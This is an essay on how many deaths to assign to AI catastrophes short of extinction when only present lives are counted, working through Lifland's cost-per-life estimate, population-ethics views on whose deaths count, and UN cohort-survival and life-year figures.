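# How many deaths to assign to AI catastrophes short of extinction when only present lives are counted

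## The lives-saved calculation and where the death toll enters it

Present-lives accounting values work that lowers the risk of a catastrophe by the expected number of deaths the work prevents among people who already exist. It gives no value to future generations. A donor can divide the money spent by the expected number of deaths prevented to get a cost per life saved, then compare it with that of a malaria programme or a vaccination drive. The method is common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because many researchers think future AI systems could kill or overpower humanity within the lifetime of people now living.

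The usual rival to counting only present lives is longtermism, the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. In an AI catastrophe, a longtermist mostly cares whether humanity keeps its future. If it does not, the loss includes everyone who might have lived over many thousands of years, a number so large that it matters little whether the event itself killed eight billion people, one billion or nobody. A longtermist can therefore leave the death toll vague, but someone who counts only present lives has to specify it because those deaths are the whole loss.

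Of four terms that writers on AI risk tend to conflate, only extinction has a death toll built into its definition. Extinction is the death of every human. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills anyone. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) seize effectively all power from humans. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, with or without deaths. A takeover may end in extinction, but it may also leave most people alive and powerless.

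### The case for arguing from present lives

The best-known statement of the case is the blogger Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Alexander was writing for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He thought they were making their pitch badly by first asking strangers to care about descendants in the year 30,000. A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so anyone under about fifty had reason to fear for their own life. Alexander saw no need to begin with a disputed piece of moral philosophy when the danger to the listener was enough. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, similarly argues that curbing existential risk seems important even without the philosophy.

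Alexander accepted that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists could disagree, and gave an example. One option lifts one billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths. Someone who counts only present lives is indifferent between them, while a longtermist chooses to try to prevent the war because future generations would otherwise never be born. Alexander considered the example contrived and doubted that such choices come up in practice.

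The example also shows how much the result depends on the death toll. If the war killed five billion people instead of ten billion, a 1% chance of preventing it would save 50 million present lives in expectation, and the poverty programme would save twice as many. A longtermist would instead need to know whether the survivors could rebuild.

### The formula

The expected number of lives saved is a product of five factors, and the cost per life follows by division:

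lives saved = population × probability of catastrophe × relative risk reduction × share killed × cohort share

cost per life saved = spending ÷ lives saved

Population is the number of people alive today. The probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens over a stated period without the programme. The relative risk reduction (r) is the fraction of that probability that the programme removes. The share killed (f) is the expected fraction of the people alive at the time who die. The cohort share (S) is the fraction of today's population still alive at the date in question if no catastrophe has happened by then. It is included because preventing a catastrophe in 2080 cannot save someone who died of old age in 2060. Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the estimate of lives saved by the same proportion, so halving the share killed doubles the cost per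 life.

The third factor causes the most trouble in practice, because "a 1% reduction" has two meanings. A relative reduction of 1% lowers a 10% risk to 9.9%. An absolute reduction of one percentage point lowers it to 9%, which is ten times as much. The gap widens as the risk gets smaller. If the risk is 1%, an absolute reduction of one point would eliminate it, while a relative reduction of 1% would lower it only to 0.99%. The formula uses relative reductions, so an absolute figure would replace both the second and third factors.

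Carl Shulman's version of the argument, for instance, uses absolute reductions in risk and counts only American lives. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation. The United States government is typically willing to spend over $5 million to save a life, so a programme achieving this for less than $16.5 trillion would pass the government's own cost-benefit test. The arithmetic is correct, but 3.3 million is 1% of the American population, so Shulman is also assuming that an existential catastrophe would kill every American.

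### Lifland's estimate

In August 2022, four months after Alexander's post, the forecaster Eli Lifland tested the claim with numbers. He found it suspicious that the same advice should follow whether or not future people count for anything, and he set their value to zero to see what was left. His calculation for AI, written out with all five factors, was this:

| Factor | Value | Where it came from |
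|---|---|---|
| Population | 8 billion | World population, rounded |
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | Toby Ord |
| Relative risk reduction | 1% | 80,000 Hours, which Lifland read as a relative figure |
| Share killed | 1 | Not stated |
| Cohort share | 1 | Not stated |
| Spending | $3 billion | $100 million a year (80,000 Hours) for 30 years (Lifland's assumption) |

Ten per cent of 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, and preventing 1% of those would save 8 million lives. Dividing $3 billion by 8 million gives $375 per life saved. Lifland compared this with the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life saved through global health work. On these numbers, saving a life through AI safety work costs one-twelfth as much.

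Lifland deferred to the 10% that Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had published in *The Precipice* (2020) as a judgement about the coming century. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had estimated some years earlier that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland could not tell how many years the spending had to last, so he assumed thirty. Ten years would have brought the cost down to $125 a life. He also could not tell whether the 1% was relative or absolute, and chose relative as the more reasonable reading. The absolute reading gives 80 million lives at $37.50 each. The 80,000 Hours figure was already old when Lifland used it, so $375 a life is useful as a worked example, but hardly as a price that a donor could expect to pay in 2026.

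Lifland's calculation left out the last two factors. He multiplied the risk by the number of people alive, which amounts to setting both factors to 1. This assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone and that everyone now living is still alive when it happens. Readers soon objected to the second assumption, since new people gradually replace the present ones over a century. The first drew less notice, but the 10% doesn't justify a share killed of 1. That figure is Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive without any prospect of running their own affairs.

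Lifland did use a partial death toll for nuclear war in the same exercise. He assumed a 40% chance of one over the century, an average toll of 5 billion from work by Luisa Rodriguez, and a price of $25 billion for a 1% relative reduction in the risk, which comes to $1,250 per life saved. The share killed is about 0.63, or 5 billion out of 8 billion people. His calculation could include this factor, and he used it where someone had estimated the deaths, but for AI he had only a probability.

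### What Lifland concluded, and the replies

Lifland regarded estimates this fragile as roughly equal if they were within a factor of ten to a hundred of one another, so he did not see the twelvefold advantage over global health as a win for Alexander. There were also other competing causes. Improving the lives of farmed animals cost an estimated $450 per equivalent human life, on an especially rough conversion, and preventing engineered pandemics cost an estimated $1,000. He concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people, because without them the case depends on claims that are far from obvious about how easily money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

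Alexander wrote that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, and that saving that many through the kind of charities GiveWell recommends would cost $30 million. Alexander argued that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk could probably buy much more than a one-in-a-million chance. Lifland replied that this was not obvious. Some funders were then discussing a target of $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, and Alexander's break-even rate works out to $3 billion for the same reduction. That is only three times the upper end of the target, a difference well within the error of such guesses.

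Lifland's own AI figures favour Alexander on this point. By those figures, $3 billion removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk, so $30 million removes one part in 100,000, ten times what Alexander needed. The two men disagreed about how far to trust a figure like that. Both assumed the apocalypse would kill everyone, which is why a one-in-a-million reduction in risk counts as 7,000 lives out of seven billion.

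Other readers raised diminishing returns. The first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk probably achieves far more than the tens of billions that may follow, so a later donor gets less for each dollar. Alexander granted that his own view rested on a sense that human extinction would be worse than even many billions of deaths. That belief is reasonable, but it falls outside a calculation that counts only present lives.

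The philosopher William MacAskill objected from the longtermist side in his reply to Alexander's post. He agreed that global catastrophes matter enormously even to someone who looks only twenty years ahead, but he thought the agreement between the two camps was fragile. People recruited through fear for their own lives might overlook a future in which AI does what its makers want and they use it to lock in bad values permanently. MacAskill believed that a large part of the future's expected value is lost this way. Such an outcome might kill nobody, and it would then score zero under the formula.

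### What a saved life costs elsewhere

Estimates of the cost per life saved are usually compared with GiveWell's. Lifland's $4,500 matches the average that GiveWell (2021) reported for funding it directed in 2020, which it illustrated with a distribution of bed nets in Guinea. There, $4,500 buys about 1,000 treated nets, of which about 795 are used, covering 1,431 people. In an ordinary year, about twelve of these people would die from any cause, and trials suggest that the nets reduce this to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that a net lasts on average, the donation averts 1.3 deaths. GiveWell lowers this to 1.0 because donations to nets lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

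The current figures sit close to the old one. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists average costs per life saved for grants made in 2022–2024:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine
- $4,500 for cash incentives that bring infants to vaccination clinics in northern Nigeria
- $5,500 for bed nets

Totals over a longer period give a similar cost per life. GiveWell estimates that it directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 and that this saved about 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,300 per life. GiveWell (2026) reported $427 million directed and 86,000 lives saved in its 2025 year, but dividing one by the other does not give a cost per life, because the money covers all grants and the count of lives covers only grants meant chiefly to reduce deaths.

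These figures are averages over past grants, and the next donation may achieve less per dollar. GiveWell's account of its method compares two March 2020 grants for the same malaria medicine, which saved a life for an estimated $2,000 in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad. Funders fill the cheapest places first, so the cost per life tends to rise as more money comes in. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would bring their support to $4.5 billion over three years, and acknowledged that each further dollar does less good as funding grows. For now, $4,500 remains a fair middle value.

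The bed-net estimate rests on better evidence than the AI estimate. Field trials and mortality records support most of its steps, but GiveWell still gives significant weight to other factors, such as an organisation's track record, because cost-effectiveness estimates have so many limitations. The 1% reduction in AI risk was an informed guess. A donor might reasonably want AI work to look much more cost-effective than bed nets before choosing to fund it instead.

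The margin depends on the two factors Lifland left out, the share killed and the cohort share. With his other inputs unchanged, AI work saves a life for less than $4,500 as long as the product of the two exceeds one twelfth, or about 8%. To beat the $450 he gave for animal welfare, the product has to exceed 83%.

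## Choosing whose deaths count: people alive now, people who will exist anyway, or everyone alive at the time

For the population in his formula for lives saved, Lifland used the eight billion people alive when he wrote, which left out everyone born between the donation and the catastrophe. If a donor gives in 2026 and the catastrophe comes in 2046, this excludes nearly everyone then under twenty, though their deaths would be as real as their parents'. Whether a donor who places no value on future generations may leave them out is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people live and who they are.

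### Making people happy and making happy people

The usual reason for ignoring future generations is the idea behind Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan, quoted by Greaves in *Population axiology*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." A couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, however good the child's life would have been. Philosophers have tried to build a theory on this idea using the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, Arrhenius (2003) suspects that much of the principle's appeal comes from a weaker idea, that outcomes differ in value only if they differ in some human good, which leaves the status of future people open. The restriction's implications depend on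 whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) point out.

Arrhenius quotes John Broome for the standard argument that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

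This argument does not apply to death, because someone who dies in a catastrophe already exists and loses the years they would otherwise have lived. One can therefore regard eight billion deaths as a disaster and the absence of later generations as no loss to anyone. The theories disagree, however, about which deaths to count.

### Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism

Presentism is the view that only people who exist now count morally. The best argument for it is probably that a moral claim needs a claimant. Someone alive in 2026 can already suffer and has something to lose, unlike someone not yet conceived. The view also gives Narveson's verdict on the childless couple without further assumptions, since the child does not exist when they decide. Many theories that judge acts by their consequences, including some person-affecting ones, imply that killing people and replacing them with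 far happier beings would in principle be right, which many people find monstrous. Presentism avoids this implication, as *Repugnance and replacement* observes, because the replacements do not exist yet, so their happiness cannot outweigh the deaths.

Necessitarianism is the view that only people who will exist whatever we choose count morally. In a choice between two options, these are the people who exist in both outcomes. According to Greaves, Peter Singer discusses the view sympathetically as "the prior existence view", and David Heyd advocates it. The argument for it starts from the idea that to harm people is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so a victim must exist in both outcomes. The victim need not be alive when the choice is made, so a donor's decision in 2026 can leave someone born in 2036 worse off if that person was going to be born anyway.

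Actualism is the view that the people who count are those who did, do or will actually exist. Greaves thinks it is perhaps the most popular of the three. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, attributes it to W. V. Quine, who wanted us to respect the interests of unborn people, but only those who will in fact be born. Quine thought there are no merely possible people, and so no interests of theirs to respect. The view also fits two common beliefs. Melinda Roberts and David Wasserman, introducing the volume that contains Arrhenius (2009), *Can the person affecting restriction solve the problems in population ethics?*, note that few of us believe we can wrong people by not bringing them into existence, yet we think we have strict duties to people who do not exist yet but will.

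### Counting everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes

A fourth option is to count everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes and give no value to creating new people afterwards. Gregory Lewis describes this approach in his discussion of necessitarianism in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). If extinction came in a hundred years, this approach would include the harm to everyone who died in it and leave out the people who could have been born later.

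The count includes some people who do not exist today and excludes others because it covers only those who lose something in the catastrophe. A ten-year-old who dies in it loses the rest of a life that has already begun. Someone who might have been born in 2060 had the catastrophe not come never exists, and so loses nothing. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a related view that an act is wrong only if it would give someone a complaint. A person we kill has a complaint, but if we don't create a person, nobody exists to complain, even though a person we create may be grateful. Pummer reports that many find this asymmetry compelling.

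A presentist, who counts only people alive now, multiplies today's population by the cohort share. Someone who counts everyone alive at the time uses the population in the year of the catastrophe instead and omits the cohort share.

### A death in 2046

Suppose a donor in 2026 can pay for a programme that will prevent a catastrophe in 2046. Without the programme, everyone will die in the catastrophe, including Maya, who will be born in 2036. Assume for now that the programme doesn't affect who is born before 2046.

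| Way of counting | Maya's death | People born after 2046 if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Does not count, because Maya does not exist in 2026 | Do not count |
| Necessitarianism | Counts, because Maya is born whether or not the donor gives | Do not count, because they exist only if the donor gives |
| Actualism | Counts, because Maya will in fact exist | Count if the donor gives, because they will then exist |
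| Everyone alive at the time | Counts, because Maya is alive when the catastrophe strikes | Do not count |

A presentist who waited until 2037 to decide would include Maya, although neither the danger nor her prospects had changed. Her parents count throughout.

### A bomb with a long timer

Lewis separates presentism from necessitarianism with the example of a bomb on a thousand-year timer. A presentist counts no victims, because nobody alive today will be there when it explodes, even though the same bomb on a five-minute timer would be mass murder. It is hard to believe that a long enough delay could make the act innocent. Grey, discussing Derek Parfit's work on future people, calls this intuition the Principle of Chronological Impartiality, which holds that distance in time is no better a reason for disregarding people's interests than distance in space.

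In Greaves's starker version, two possible futures have equally many people, none of whom exists yet. Everyone lives in bliss in one and in hell in the other. Presentism implies that the two futures are equally good, which Greaves calls obviously absurd.

A presentist might answer that the bomb harms people alive today, because they care about what becomes of their cities and descendants and the bomb defeats those hopes. This answer correctly counts the bomb as bad, but for the wrong reason. It implies that the bomb would be harmless if people alive today stopped caring, and it still gives no weight to the people the bomb kills.

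The second difficulty is that a presentist's preferences change as new people are born. Suppose a presentist official in 2026 must choose which of two towns to protect against a flood expected in 2046. The flood would kill 60 people in the first town, all of them already alive, and 100 in the second, 55 of them not yet born. The official protects the first town, because 60 is more than 45. By 2045 all 160 people exist, so the official now wants to protect the second town and would pay to switch. The official has learned nothing new about the flood and could have predicted this change of mind in 2026.

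Lewis compares spending a billion dollars on extinction risk in 2018 with spending it in 2028, assuming it achieves the same small cut in the same yearly risk. A presentist in 2018 values the later spending less, because some people alive in 2018 will have died by 2028 and people born since then count for little. A comment below the post adds that favouring one's own time in this way may be self-defeating. If every generation looks after only the people alive at the time, each may end up worse off than if all had made some provision for their successors.

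A presentist can reply that new people bring new claims. Parents change their priorities when a child is born, and people don't call them inconsistent. But parents also prepare for a child they expect, while the official, who counts only people alive now, has no reason to prepare for people not yet born.

Greaves found few if any serious defenders of presentism, and most people who use it in arguments about existential risk do not believe it either. Lifland, for one, ignored future people only as a test. Presentism suits such a test because the presentist death count can never exceed the count for everyone alive at the time, since the people alive in 2046 will include every member of today's population who has lived that long. A programme that is cost-effective when only present people are counted is therefore also cost-effective when everyone alive at the time is counted.

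### When the programme changes who is born

The table above assumes that the donor's choice does not affect who is born, which is almost certainly false. In 1983 Parfit compared two energy policies, one of which gives people a slightly higher standard of living over the next two centuries. The choice of policy changes the details of people's lives and so, increasingly over time, whom they marry. After two hundred years, the particular people alive under one policy would not have existed under the other. Pummer makes the same point about a policy on carbon emissions, which would change when and how children are conceived. Even a short delay can result in a different child.

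Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. Parfit also illustrates it with a girl who has a child while very young and gives him a poor start in life. We may think she should have waited, but she would then have had a different child. So unless this child's life is worse than nothing, we cannot say that having him was worse for him.

The programme against the 2046 catastrophe has the same effect. If the donor gives, the programme hires people, some of whom move to new cities and meet new partners, and the disturbance spreads. By 2035 it has reached Maya's parents, who conceive at a different moment and have a son, Leo, instead of Maya. Because each child's existence depends on the donor's choice, a strict necessitarian has to ignore them both. That leaves the population of 2026, children already in the womb, and the few later ones whose conception the programme has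 not yet disturbed, which is very nearly the presentist's list.

The bomb example has the same problem. Over a thousand years, planting the bomb would change who is born, so the people it killed would not otherwise have existed. Lewis's claim that the bomber acts wrongly under necessitarianism holds only on a looser reading.

Arrhenius shows how badly the strict reading can go wrong. Suppose a country can adopt an energy policy that makes its present inhabitants slightly better off but produces waste that will make future people miserable. If it declines, different people will exist in the future and have very good lives. On the strict reading, only the present inhabitants count, because the miserable people and the happy people each exist in only one of the outcomes. The present inhabitants gain slightly from the policy, so the strict reading ranks it as better.

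The strict reading can rank outcomes in a circle. Arrhenius imagines three outcomes, A, B and C, each containing two of three groups of people. The group in both A and B is better off in B, the group in both B and C is better off in C, and the group in both C and A is better off in A. If we compare each pair of outcomes only by the people who exist in both, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

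Necessitarians also cannot always tell whether a person counts until they have the full list of options. In an example from Greaves, a person who exists under both of two options stops counting once a third becomes available under which that person is never born. This can reverse the ranking of the original two, although nobody's life has changed under either. A donor who held this view would count Maya's death only until someone thought of an alternative that would have prevented her birth.

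The obvious reply is to stop tracking particular people and instead compare population sizes, or pair each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, so that Leo stands in for Maya. Hare summarises his paper "Voices from Another World" along similar lines, saying that sometimes what matters is how things would have gone for whoever had occupied your place, even if no such person ever comes to exist. Christopher Meacham's theory, which Greaves discusses, specifies which people in different outcomes count as counterparts.

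Arrhenius takes an example from Parfit that shows the appeal of treating different possible children as counterparts. One medical programme treats a condition during pregnancy, so that 1,000 children are born without a disability they would otherwise have had. Another advises women to postpone conception for two months, so that 1,000 different children are born without the disability in place of 1,000 with it. Many people think the programmes are equally good. Only the first makes any particular child better off, but both achieve the same thing if each child conceived later is the counterpart of the child who would have been conceived earlier.

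The drawback is that the original argument for necessitarianism no longer applies, because it requires a victim to be worse off than that same person would have been, and Leo is merely better off than Maya would have been. *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare* examines versions of the counterpart approach by Hare and Ralf Bader as a middle way between counting particular people and ignoring identity, and finds this middle way unsound. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against every person-affecting view, whether it tracks particular people (the narrow kind) or lets one stand in for another (the wide kind). He argues that narrow views must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts in a single case, and that wide views face problems when an agent makes two choices in succession. Thornley thinks one plausible implication is that individuals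 and governments should do more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century.

### When an act is right only if someone does it

Actualists have a different problem, because which people are actual depends partly on what we do. Hare distinguished two versions of the view. On strong actualism, whether an option is right depends on how it compares with the alternatives for the people who exist given what the agent in fact does. On weak actualism, the agent assesses each option by considering only the people who would exist if she chose it. Gustafsson sets weak actualism aside because it violates compelling principles about how obligation and permission are related, so the debate mostly concerns the strong version.

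In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer tests strong actualism with two imaginary people. One of them, Joy, would have a happy life if we created her. On strong actualism, if we create Joy, doing so was obligatory, because it is better for her and worse for nobody. If we don't, either choice was permissible, because Joy never exists to be worse off. Spencer accepts this and thinks it explains why nobody does wrong by remaining childless.

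The other imaginary person, Misery, would have a wretched life. Under actualism, creating Misery is wrong if we do it, but if we refrain, it would have been permissible, because nobody exists for whom it would have been bad. Spencer regards this second verdict as plainly false and proposes stable actualism, under which an option that would be wrong if chosen is wrong whatever the agent chooses. This makes creating Misery wrong either way and leaves the treatment of Joy unchanged.

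Averting extinction resembles creating Joy. If the donor gives and humanity survives, the generations born after 2046 become actual. On Spencer's assumption that a happy life is better for a person than never existing, the gift then benefits every happy person in those generations, which restores the case for longtermism. If the donor does not give, those people never exist, and the case for giving rests on the people who die in 2046. The gift is therefore worth a few billion lives if the donor withholds it, and vastly more if the donor makes it and humanity survives. A value that depends on the choice in this way cannot be used in a formula meant to leave out future generations.

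An actualist can avoid this problem by agreeing with Broome that existing is never better for someone than never existing. Later generations still count as actual, but bringing them into existence does not benefit them, so the gift is good because it prevents the deaths of people alive in 2046. If the programme does not affect births before 2046, this gives the same number as counting everyone alive at the time.

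This no longer holds if the gift causes Leo to be born instead of Maya. If the donor withholds the money, Maya is born and dies at ten, but the gift would have prevented her birth rather than saved her. If the donor gives, Leo is born and was never in danger. Either way, no child who exists has a shorter life than that child could have had.

Gustafsson adds an objection based on two successive choices. An agent can stop at once, in which case only Alice exists, with a well-being of 3. Or the agent can continue, which ensures that Bob exists too, and then choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5 or giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. At the second choice both people would be actual, so an actualist who adds up well-being would give Alice 2 and Bob 5, for a total of 7 rather than 5. The agent foresees this and stops at once, counting only Alice because Bob will not in fact exist, and preferring that she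 get 3 rather than 2. An agent who follows the theory at each step therefore leaves the only person who counts worse off than she could have been, since continuing and then choosing the other outcome would have given her 4. Gustafsson also considers an agent who aims for the best available plan without predicting the later choice. That agent continues so that Alice can get 4, but once Bob's interests also count, switches to the outcome that gives Bob 5 and Alice only 2.

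### Difficulties with the fourth count

Counting everyone alive at the time includes the bomb's victims, since they are alive when it explodes. It also includes Maya and Leo, provided the donor counts the number of deaths without needing to identify who dies. Some child will be ten years old in 2046, whoever that turns out to be, and the catastrophe takes the rest of that child's life. The relevant comparison is between the catastrophe happening to the people alive then and not happening to them, with everything up to that moment held fixed. This relies on the looser reading of necessitarianism, and anyone persuaded by Thornley will object to it on the same grounds.

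Its other half, that creating people has no value, cannot mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the world without them. Greaves reports Broome's refutation of that reading. We could add someone with a well-being of 5 or the same person with a well-being of 100. If each result were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two would be equally good, which they clearly are not. The fourth count therefore works only as a rule for assessing the harm a catastrophe does, not for ranking all possible worlds from best to worst.

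The rule also leaves out future lives that would be miserable. A commenter on Lewis's post observes that most advocates of person-affecting views want bad future lives to matter even though good ones do not. Another replies that anyone really committed to this view should probably favour extinction, since it would end future suffering. Arrhenius doubts that this asymmetry can be defended. Broome's argument implies that if never existing cannot be worse for someone, it cannot be better for them either.

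The count has a more awkward problem because it resembles what Greaves calls harm-minimisation theories. On these theories, a person is harmed to the extent that their life falls short of the best life they could have had, and the best outcome is the one with the least total harm. A happy child who dies at ten adds to that total, even though a child who is never born adds nothing. These theories therefore give us a reason to avoid creating people with very good lives if those lives could have been better. This is known as the problem of improvable life avoidance.

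Under the fourth count, a government could likewise reduce expected deaths in 2046 by discouraging births in 2036, though nobody would call that saving lives. A donor can avoid this absurd result by treating the number of births before the catastrophe as fixed and crediting the programme only with the deaths it prevents among people alive when it happens.

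## How many of today's people will still be alive when a catastrophe strikes

Lifland's calculation set the cohort share to 1, but the number of today's people still alive falls every year. Those who remain also grow older, so each has fewer years left to lose. Population projections show how large both effects are.

### Computing the cohort share

Everyone aged 20 or over in 2045 was already alive in 2025, and nobody younger was. The cohort share after t years therefore needs only two numbers:

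S(t) = people aged t or more, t years from now ÷ people alive today

The standard source for both is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest revision. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next. The projections advance one year at a time and track each year of age, according to the UN Population Division's *WPP2024 Methodology*, so anyone with the full dataset can compute S for any year.

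For some years, published summaries give enough data to calculate the share of today's people who will still be alive. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) lists the UN's world totals, and Liu's *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (2024) gives the numbers below certain ages. The UN projects 8,569 million people in 2030, of whom 645 million will be under five. The other 7,924 million were alive in 2025, when the world had 8,232 million people, so S(5), the share still alive after five years, is 96.3%. For 2050, the UN projects 9,664 million people, of whom 3,251 million will be under 25. That leaves 6,413 million, or 77.9% of the 2025 population.

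| Years after 2025 | Year | World population (billions) | Alive since 2025 (billions) | Born since 2025 (billions) | Cohort share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2030 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 96% |
| 10 | 2035 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 92% |
| 20 | 2045 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 83% |
| 30 | 2055 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 72% |
| 50 | 2075 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 48% |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The cohort shares for 2035, 2045 and 2055 are estimates, which assume that yearly deaths rise steadily as the group ages. About 308 million of the people alive in 2025 will die by 2030, or 62 million a year. Another 1.5 billion will die between 2030 and 2050, or 76 million a year. Other starting years give similar results. Of the people alive in 2020, 92% will be alive in 2030, and of those alive in 2030, 82% will be alive in 2050.

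The 2075 figure is the sum of two estimates, one for people who will be 65 or over and one for those who will be between 50 and 64. The United Nations expects people aged 65 or over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. Liu's figures imply that there will be about 2.2 billion children then, which suggests a little over 2.1 billion people aged 65 or over in 2075. The younger group will come from the two billion children who were under 15 in 2025. If nine in ten of them live that long, just over 3.9 billion of today's people will still be alive in 2075.

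The cohort share is more dependable than most long-range population figures because everyone it covers has already been born, so it depends only on death rates. A donor who counts everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe needs a figure that also depends on birth rates. For a catastrophe in 2045, that donor would use 9.4 billion, 38% more than the 6.8 billion who have been alive since 2025. By 2075, the full count is 2.6 times the number who have been alive since 2025.

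### A table that overstates the deaths

A participant in a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI risk, shared a much gloomier table obtained from ChatGPT. The participant used it to argue that if AI could greatly extend human life, people who care only about the present generation should worry that most of it will die of old age while developers wait for safer systems.

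| Year | Dead by then, LessWrong table | Dead by then, UN projections | Deaths a year in the preceding decade, LessWrong table | Deaths a year in the preceding decade, UN projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 8% | 8% | 65 million | 64 million |
| 2045 | 25% | 17% | 135 million | 76 million |
| 2055 | 49% | 28% | 200 million | 87 million |

The forum's figures and the UN projections agree for the first decade, then diverge quickly. For the forum's figures to be right, yearly deaths among today's people would have to triple between the first decade and the third. Ageing does raise yearly deaths, but much more slowly than that. The forum's figures are also too high in a comparison that needs no interpolation, since its table has 25% of today's people dead by 2045, while the UN projections have 22% dead by 2050.

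The world's age structure also rules out the 2055 figure. Visic gives a median age of 31.1 for 2026, so about half of humanity is older than 31. If nobody younger than that died before 2055, nearly everyone now over 31 would have to die by then to reach 49%, leaving hardly anyone over 60.

The table extends to 2075, when it lists 86% of today's people as dead, leaving 1.15 billion survivors. But there were two billion children under 15 in 2025. Even if every survivor came from that group, more than 40% of those children would have to die before turning 65.

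The error matters to the argument about delay. According to the UN's figures, half of today's people will have died by the early 2070s, not by 2055. The participant's claim that most people now alive would be dead after a fifty-year wait is still true, but only barely, since 52% would have died.

### Lives and life-years

Counting lives gives the death of an 80-year-old in 2045 the same weight as that of a 20-year-old. A donor who thinks the younger person loses more can count life-years instead.

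The life-years lost in a death are the remaining life expectancy at that age, the average number of further years that people of that age would have lived. Subtracting the person's age from life expectancy at birth gives the wrong answer, because the figure at birth includes people who die young. Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections* (2024) puts world life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years in 2024. Subtraction would therefore give a 75-year-old -1.7 remaining years, whereas people who have reached 75 can expect roughly another ten.

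For a catastrophe in year T, the full calculation is:

life-years lost = sum over all ages of (today's people who are that age in year T × remaining life expectancy at that age)

The cohort share, S(t), can be used to calculate the life-years that today's people would have lived after T without the catastrophe. Each person who would still have been alive in a given year adds one life-year, so the total is today's population multiplied by the area under S(t) from T onwards. The area under the whole curve is the average remaining life of everyone now living.

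People alive today have an average of about 48 years left to live. This estimate uses the cohort shares above and assumes that 17% of today's people will still be alive in 2100, when the youngest will be about 75, and that nearly all of them will die by 2125. Those still alive in 2045 will have an average of about 36 years left, and those still alive in 2075 about 20.

Life-years therefore fall much faster than lives. In 2035, 92% of today's people will still be alive, but 80% of their life-years will still be to come. The figures are 83% and 62% for 2045, and 72% and 46% for 2055. By 2075, 48% of the people and 20% of the life-years will remain.

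Counting life-years instead of lives also affects the comparison with bed nets, because malaria programmes mostly save young children. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years, a round figure, then $4,500 per life is $75 per life-year. On Lifland's inputs, with everyone dying in 2045, AI work costs about $450 per life and $13 per life-year. AI work's original twelvefold advantage shrinks to tenfold in lives and about sixfold in life-years.

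### If AI lengthens lives

The UN projections include ordinary medical progress, with life expectancy at birth rising to 77.4 years by 2054, according to Population Matters. They do not include the much larger gains that some people expect from advanced AI.

Such gains can make only a limited difference to a count of lives, since S cannot exceed 1. If nobody now alive died before 2045, the number of lives at stake in that year would rise by a fifth. The effect would be smaller if the catastrophe came soon after the AI breakthrough, because new treatments would have had little time to save anyone.

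A count of life-years has no such ceiling. If treatments gave each survivor in 2045 another 20 years, the average loss would rise from 36 years to 56. A 10% chance of living for another thousand years would raise it to about 132. The guess about longevity would then affect the estimate more than the UN projection does, so a donor should report life-years both with and without that guess.

Under the same assumption, delay itself leads to deaths. About 62 million of today's people die each year, or 0.75% of them. If advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, postponing it by a year saves present lives only if the delay lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Participants in the LessWrong discussion rounded this to 1%. One of them thought that a delay of about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably meet even this threshold, especially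 if weaker systems under human control could reduce deaths in the meantime. Another proposed spending the AI industry's research money directly on longevity, which would carry almost no risk of extinction. The participant who had posted the table doubted that money would produce progress in medical research so readily.

These objections apply to programmes that work by slowing AI down. If a programme makes AI safer without postponing it, there are no deaths from delay to subtract.

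### Averaging over possible dates

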